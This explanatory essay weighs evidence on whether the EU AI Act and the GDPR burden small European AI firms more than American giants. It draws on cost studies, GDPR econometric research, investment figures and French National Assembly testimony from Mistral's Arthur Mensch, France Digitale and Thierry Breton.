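A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Under the AI Act, every provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, co-wrote the cost study behind the Commission's proposal. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that a new quality management system costs 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and another 71,400 euros a year to maintain.

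Suppose the Lyon firm with the hiring tool has a turnover of 3 million euros and a large competitor has a turnover of 3 billion. Both start without a quality system and pay for maintenance from the first year.

| | Lyon firm | Large competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | €3 million | €3 billion |
| First-year cost | €264,400–401,400 | €264,400–401,400 |
| Share of turnover, first year | 8.8–13.4% | 0.009–0.013% |
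| Share of turnover, each later year | 2.4% | 0.002% |

If the Lyon firm normally keeps a tenth of its turnover as profit, the first year's costs would take up most or all of that profit. The competitor's profit would barely change.

The example shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. A company with 3 billion in sales probably has more products to document, so its real bill would be higher. According to CEPS, a firm pays the full amount only if it has no quality system already, and later products cost less. The figures also date from the 2021 proposal, and the final Act allows small firms a simpler system. But quality management is only one of the duties. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article hostile to the Act, cites a 2025 estimate by the German AI Association of 300,000 euros a year, over 200,000 of it for certification. The association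 represents companies that would have to pay, and a hiring tool needs no outside certificate.

Estimates for the whole economy are much less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, predicted that the Act would cost Europe more than 30 billion euros by 2025. CEPS objected that the centre had applied CEPS's estimate of 17% extra cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had meant the 17% only for high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only for companies that did none of the required work already. Ben Mueller, who wrote the centre's study, had already explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that his figure included quality management. Commission staff had left that out, reasoning that most AI companies already had such systems. He thought, rightly, that the dispute was essentially about how much AI would count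 as high-risk.

These costs favour large companies, most of which happen to be American in the technology sector. Nationality itself makes no difference, since a Texas start-up that sells hiring software in France pays the same as the Lyon firm, and Siemens can absorb the cost as easily as Microsoft. But an American start-up, unlike the Lyon firm, can grow big in its home market before paying for European compliance. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford writes in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (2026) that the industry has so far fended off binding regulation in the United States.

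The Act puts its extra duties for general-purpose models on the most powerful ones, which come largely from American companies. The cost of complying also looks small beside the cost of building a model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on Parliament's draft of these duties, allowed for five staff working full-time for three months on each model, plus outside evaluations. Even at 500,000 euros a year per person, the staff would cost 625,000 euros, while Mistral is spending about a billion on research and development this year. Delay, legal risk and limits on training data could matter more than salaries, but they are much harder to price.

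### What happened after the GDPR

Alexandre predicted in 2018 that the GDPR would hinder European companies more than the tech giants. Economists have been able to test this because the law took effect in Europe on a single day, 25 May 2018, but not in the United States. They compare how Europe and the United States changed after that date, assuming that both would have followed parallel trends without the law.

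In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European and American ventures. After the law took effect, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell 17.6% relative to America, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6%. These are large effects, but the study covers only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how the law would work.

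*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to measure how firms responded to the GDPR. European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the price of data.

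The evidence closest to Alexandre's "gift" concerns the outside companies that websites use for advertising and measuring their traffic. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, and tended to drop the smaller ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

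So a European law did, for a while, strengthen two of the companies on Alexandre's list, and it made data more expensive for European firms. The higher cost of data directly affects AI, because companies that train models on personal data must obey the GDPR. The findings are weaker evidence about the AI Act itself. The GDPR immediately reached almost every business with customers or employees, while the Commission expected the Act's high-risk duties to cover 5 to 15% of AI systems. The GDPR also restricts an input that firms share and trade, whereas the Act mostly regulates finished products. A fall in venture deals on the scale of 2018 is therefore possible in fields such as hiring and medical AI, but there is little reason to expect one across the industry.

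### A gap older than the Act

American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10%, according to figures Bradford cites. That leaves about 20% for everyone else, including Europe. Bradford expects Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend close to $700 billion on AI in 2026.

Private investment is just as lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, and that American private investment in generative AI far exceeded that of China and Europe combined. These figures understate total Chinese investment because the state provides much of the money there.

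A 2022 analysis of AI companies worth over a billion dollars found that 292 had emerged in the United States and 46 in Britain, Switzerland and Germany together. These figures don't explain the gap, but they show that it existed two years before the AI Act entered into force. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU and don't have to copy the Act, so their future counts will be a useful comparison with those of EU countries.

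Cloud computing shows a similar pattern. Maya Noël, head of the start-up and investor association France Digitale, told a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence that European providers' share of their home market fell from 27% in 2017 to 16% in 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2026). The AI Act cannot have caused that fall, though the GDPR, which took effect during that period, might have contributed. Noël blamed investment, saying that the European companies kept growing but their American competitors grew faster and reinvested the proceeds in research.

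China ranks second in the world in AI, although Bradford describes its rules as ambitious and its language models must also comply with state censorship. That is hard to reconcile with the view that heavy regulation explains why countries fall behind. It hardly proves that regulation is harmless, though, because China also has a vast home market and strong public funding, and these advantages can outweigh any harm from regulation.

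### A survey and a count of departures

Surveys can show what founders plan to do, which investment totals miss. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the Munich-based initiative appliedAI and several partner associations questioned 113 European AI start-ups. A third thought their systems would count as high-risk, at least twice the Commission's highest estimate. Half expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. However, the start-ups were judging a draft, those most worried about it had the most reason to answer, and a start-up could consider moving without committing to it.

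Fredrik Erixon, who heads the free-market think tank ECIPE in Brussels, writes in *Europe's AI overregulation* (2026) that he has kept a tally since spring 2024 of AI companies that left Europe because of its overregulation of AI. The tally had reached 74 by March 2026. A member of the German technology scene who heard him mention it asked his own network of start-ups and reported 136 that had left in 18 months because of the Act's complexity. Erixon says these companies moved everything, including development, unlike the many that only register abroad.

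He published no list of names and did not explain how he established why each company left. The second figure comes from one person's contacts, and it is unclear how many companies appear in both counts. Neither count comes with the total number of European AI start-ups, which is needed to calculate a rate, or with a figure for departures before the Act. Erixon does not say whether any companies moved the other way.

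The reason founders leave is the hardest part to establish. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 European scientists and business leaders, points out that founders often move to the United States when they raise money there. The signatories blame shortages of capital and support as well as regulation. A founder who moves to be near an American investor may sincerely mention the AI Act too, and would then appear in Erixon's tally.

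Erixon remarks that driving out so many companies was "quite a feat" for a regulation not yet fully in force. Companies can act on rules they expect, so this timing doesn't refute him. But the departures he counted were responses to predicted rules, and the predictions often changed later, when the EU delayed the high-risk duties. His best example is Siemens. He quotes its head, Roland Busch, as saying that much of the firm's planned billion euros for industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Siemens is large and has plenty of lawyers, so the small-firm argument cannot explain its decision.

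### Mistral and France Digitale before the National Assembly

Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, is better placed than most to describe how European rules burden an AI company. He testified under oath to the same inquiry on 12 May 2026, when Mistral had 1,000 employees and was valued at 12 billion euros. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) contains his full answers.

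Mensch agreed with much of what Alexandre says about regulation. He said it favours big companies, especially in technology, because only solid firms can bear the extra cost. He added that new rules set off a lobbying contest, which the Americans win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels. He also complained that laws on data, copyright and AI overlap and are enforced by a separate authority in each of the 27 member states.

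Mistral has five people working on compliance with these rules, which Mensch called tiresome but manageable. They make up half a percent of his staff, whereas one compliance officer would be a tenth of a ten-person start-up. He thought a new founder would be frightened and want to go to America, and said France was losing many entrepreneurs this way, though he gave no number.

But when the chair asked what he meant by heavy regulation, he began with the lack of a unified market, which he called the main burden. Mistral had to set up a legal entity in each of about ten European countries and learn each one's labour law, taxes and rules on stock options. Most of these laws are national, and repealing the AI Act would leave them in place.

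Mensch spent far more of the hearing on electricity, capital and customers. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes 50 billion dollars of investment over five years. Mistral hopes to reach one gigawatt by 2029, and he considers even that too little. France has a surplus of nearly nine gigawatts, but he expects richer American companies to buy most of it within two years. Europe has no pension funds able to finance projects on this scale, so he looks for money abroad. He wants governments to buy European AI, as the US government has bought American technology since the 1940s.

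Noël, who had also testified to the inquiry under oath, on 16 April, put even less weight on regulation. She said Europe's dependence came primarily from a lack of European products. She argued that further rules would not cure this, but did not say that existing rules were harmless. She compared nearly 200 billion dollars of US federal support for research in 2023 with 127 billion from the EU and its member states. She also said that foreign suppliers can compete for about 80% of public contracts in Europe but only 30% in the United States. Her research figures, like Alexandre's, cover every field, not just AI.

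She also cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that differences between national rules inside the EU act like a hidden tax of 110% on services. In this case regulation does hold companies back, because it differs from country to country. Noël supports the EU's laws on digital platforms and competition, and complained that the Commission was not applying them well enough.

Both witnesses testified under oath, but they were not neutral judges of industrial policy that would benefit them. Mistral sells to governments, and France Digitale's members want public money. Their testimony is therefore more telling where it goes against what one would expect. Mensch had good reason to blame the AI Act for Mistral's difficulties, but he ranked it below the fragmented market as an obstacle.

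### The case for European rules

Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who proposed the Act, defended it in a Commission statement of June 2023, arguing that regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate. A hospital, for example, may hesitate to buy diagnostic software when nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes or which tests it must pass. Clear rules can settle both questions and create a market. But Breton offered no evidence of this effect, and the Act has so far supplied little certainty because its standards are late and its deadlines have been moved.

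Breton told the inquiry on 15 April 2026 that people who say America innovates and Europe regulates are "useful idiots" who speak for the American giants, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026). He argued instead that Facebook could grow quickly among 330 million consumers with one language, while a European founder faced 27 countries with conflicting rules. He had therefore chosen regulations that apply directly in every member state, so that companies would deal with a single European law.

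Bradford's defence of EU regulation has more to do with power than growth. She coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe when companies adopt them to sell there. In AI, she thinks developers may build all their systems to European standards to avoid training a separate version for each market. If so, American companies would bear part of the compliance cost at home too, and growing outside the EU would be less of an advantage. This is more plausible for large models, which are expensive to train twice, than for hiring software, whose maker can offer different features in different countries. It also depends on enforcement of the Act, which Bradford notes the EU is already revising.

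She thinks Europe is unlikely to match the United States or China in large language models, and she doesn't claim that setting the rules will make it a leader in building AI. She advises it to concentrate on applications and on getting businesses to adopt them. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, takes the same position. Bruegel argues that a lead in developing models is temporary because competitors soon copy them, and that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it obeys. It wants the EU to enforce its laws more firmly and to adapt the best available models to European industry.

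This advice has a problem that neither Bradford nor Bruegel addresses. The Act's high-risk duties fall on applications, so if Europe's best chance lies there, a badly designed rule for high-risk systems would do more damage than a badly designed rule for large language models would. Busch's complaint was about industrial AI, where Europe is supposed to be strong.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

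Breton and Mensch disagree about almost everything to do with regulation, but both blame Europe's divided market for its lag, as does Noël. The signatories of the October 2026 letter include Yann LeCun and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, according to Euronews' *Des leaders technologiques européens pressent l'UE d'agir* (2026). The first of their five demands is simpler rules. Their concrete proposals under that heading are a single set of company rules for the whole EU and common treatment of stock options, neither of which would change the AI Act.

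Breton and Mensch disagree about whether EU law makes this better or worse. Breton argues that one AI Act replaces 27 national ones. Mensch sees it as one more text on top of the others, with 27 authorities to interpret it. Both can be right, since a common law helps only as far as national authorities apply it in the same way. France Digitale's experience gives Breton some support. Noël objected to a French bill that would have made AI developers prove they had not used protected works, because it would apply only in France and drive developers elsewhere. She wanted a European solution.

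The cost estimates and the GDPR studies support Alexandre's claim that new rules hurt small firms most. The investment figures weaken his claim that such rules explain much of the gap with the United States, because American companies were far ahead before the Act and its compliance costs are tiny compared with what they spend. A rule can therefore be a serious burden for a small European firm even if it has almost nothing to do with why Europe has no equivalent of Google.

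The disagreement between Bruegel and Mensch is harder to settle. Bruegel thinks Europe can buy or copy what others develop. Mensch, whose company routinely makes small models from large ones, told the inquiry that this technique lowers costs but does not let a latecomer catch up. He also warned that a foreign supplier can cut off access, and that 90% of the value goes elsewhere if Europe provides only the electricity. Even a small handicap for European developers does serious harm if Mensch is right, but matters little if Bruegel is right, as long as European companies use AI well.

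Economists may be able to test the Act directly after December 2027. They could compare European start-ups in the high-risk fields with European start-ups in other kinds of AI, and both with their American counterparts, much as they did for the GDPR.
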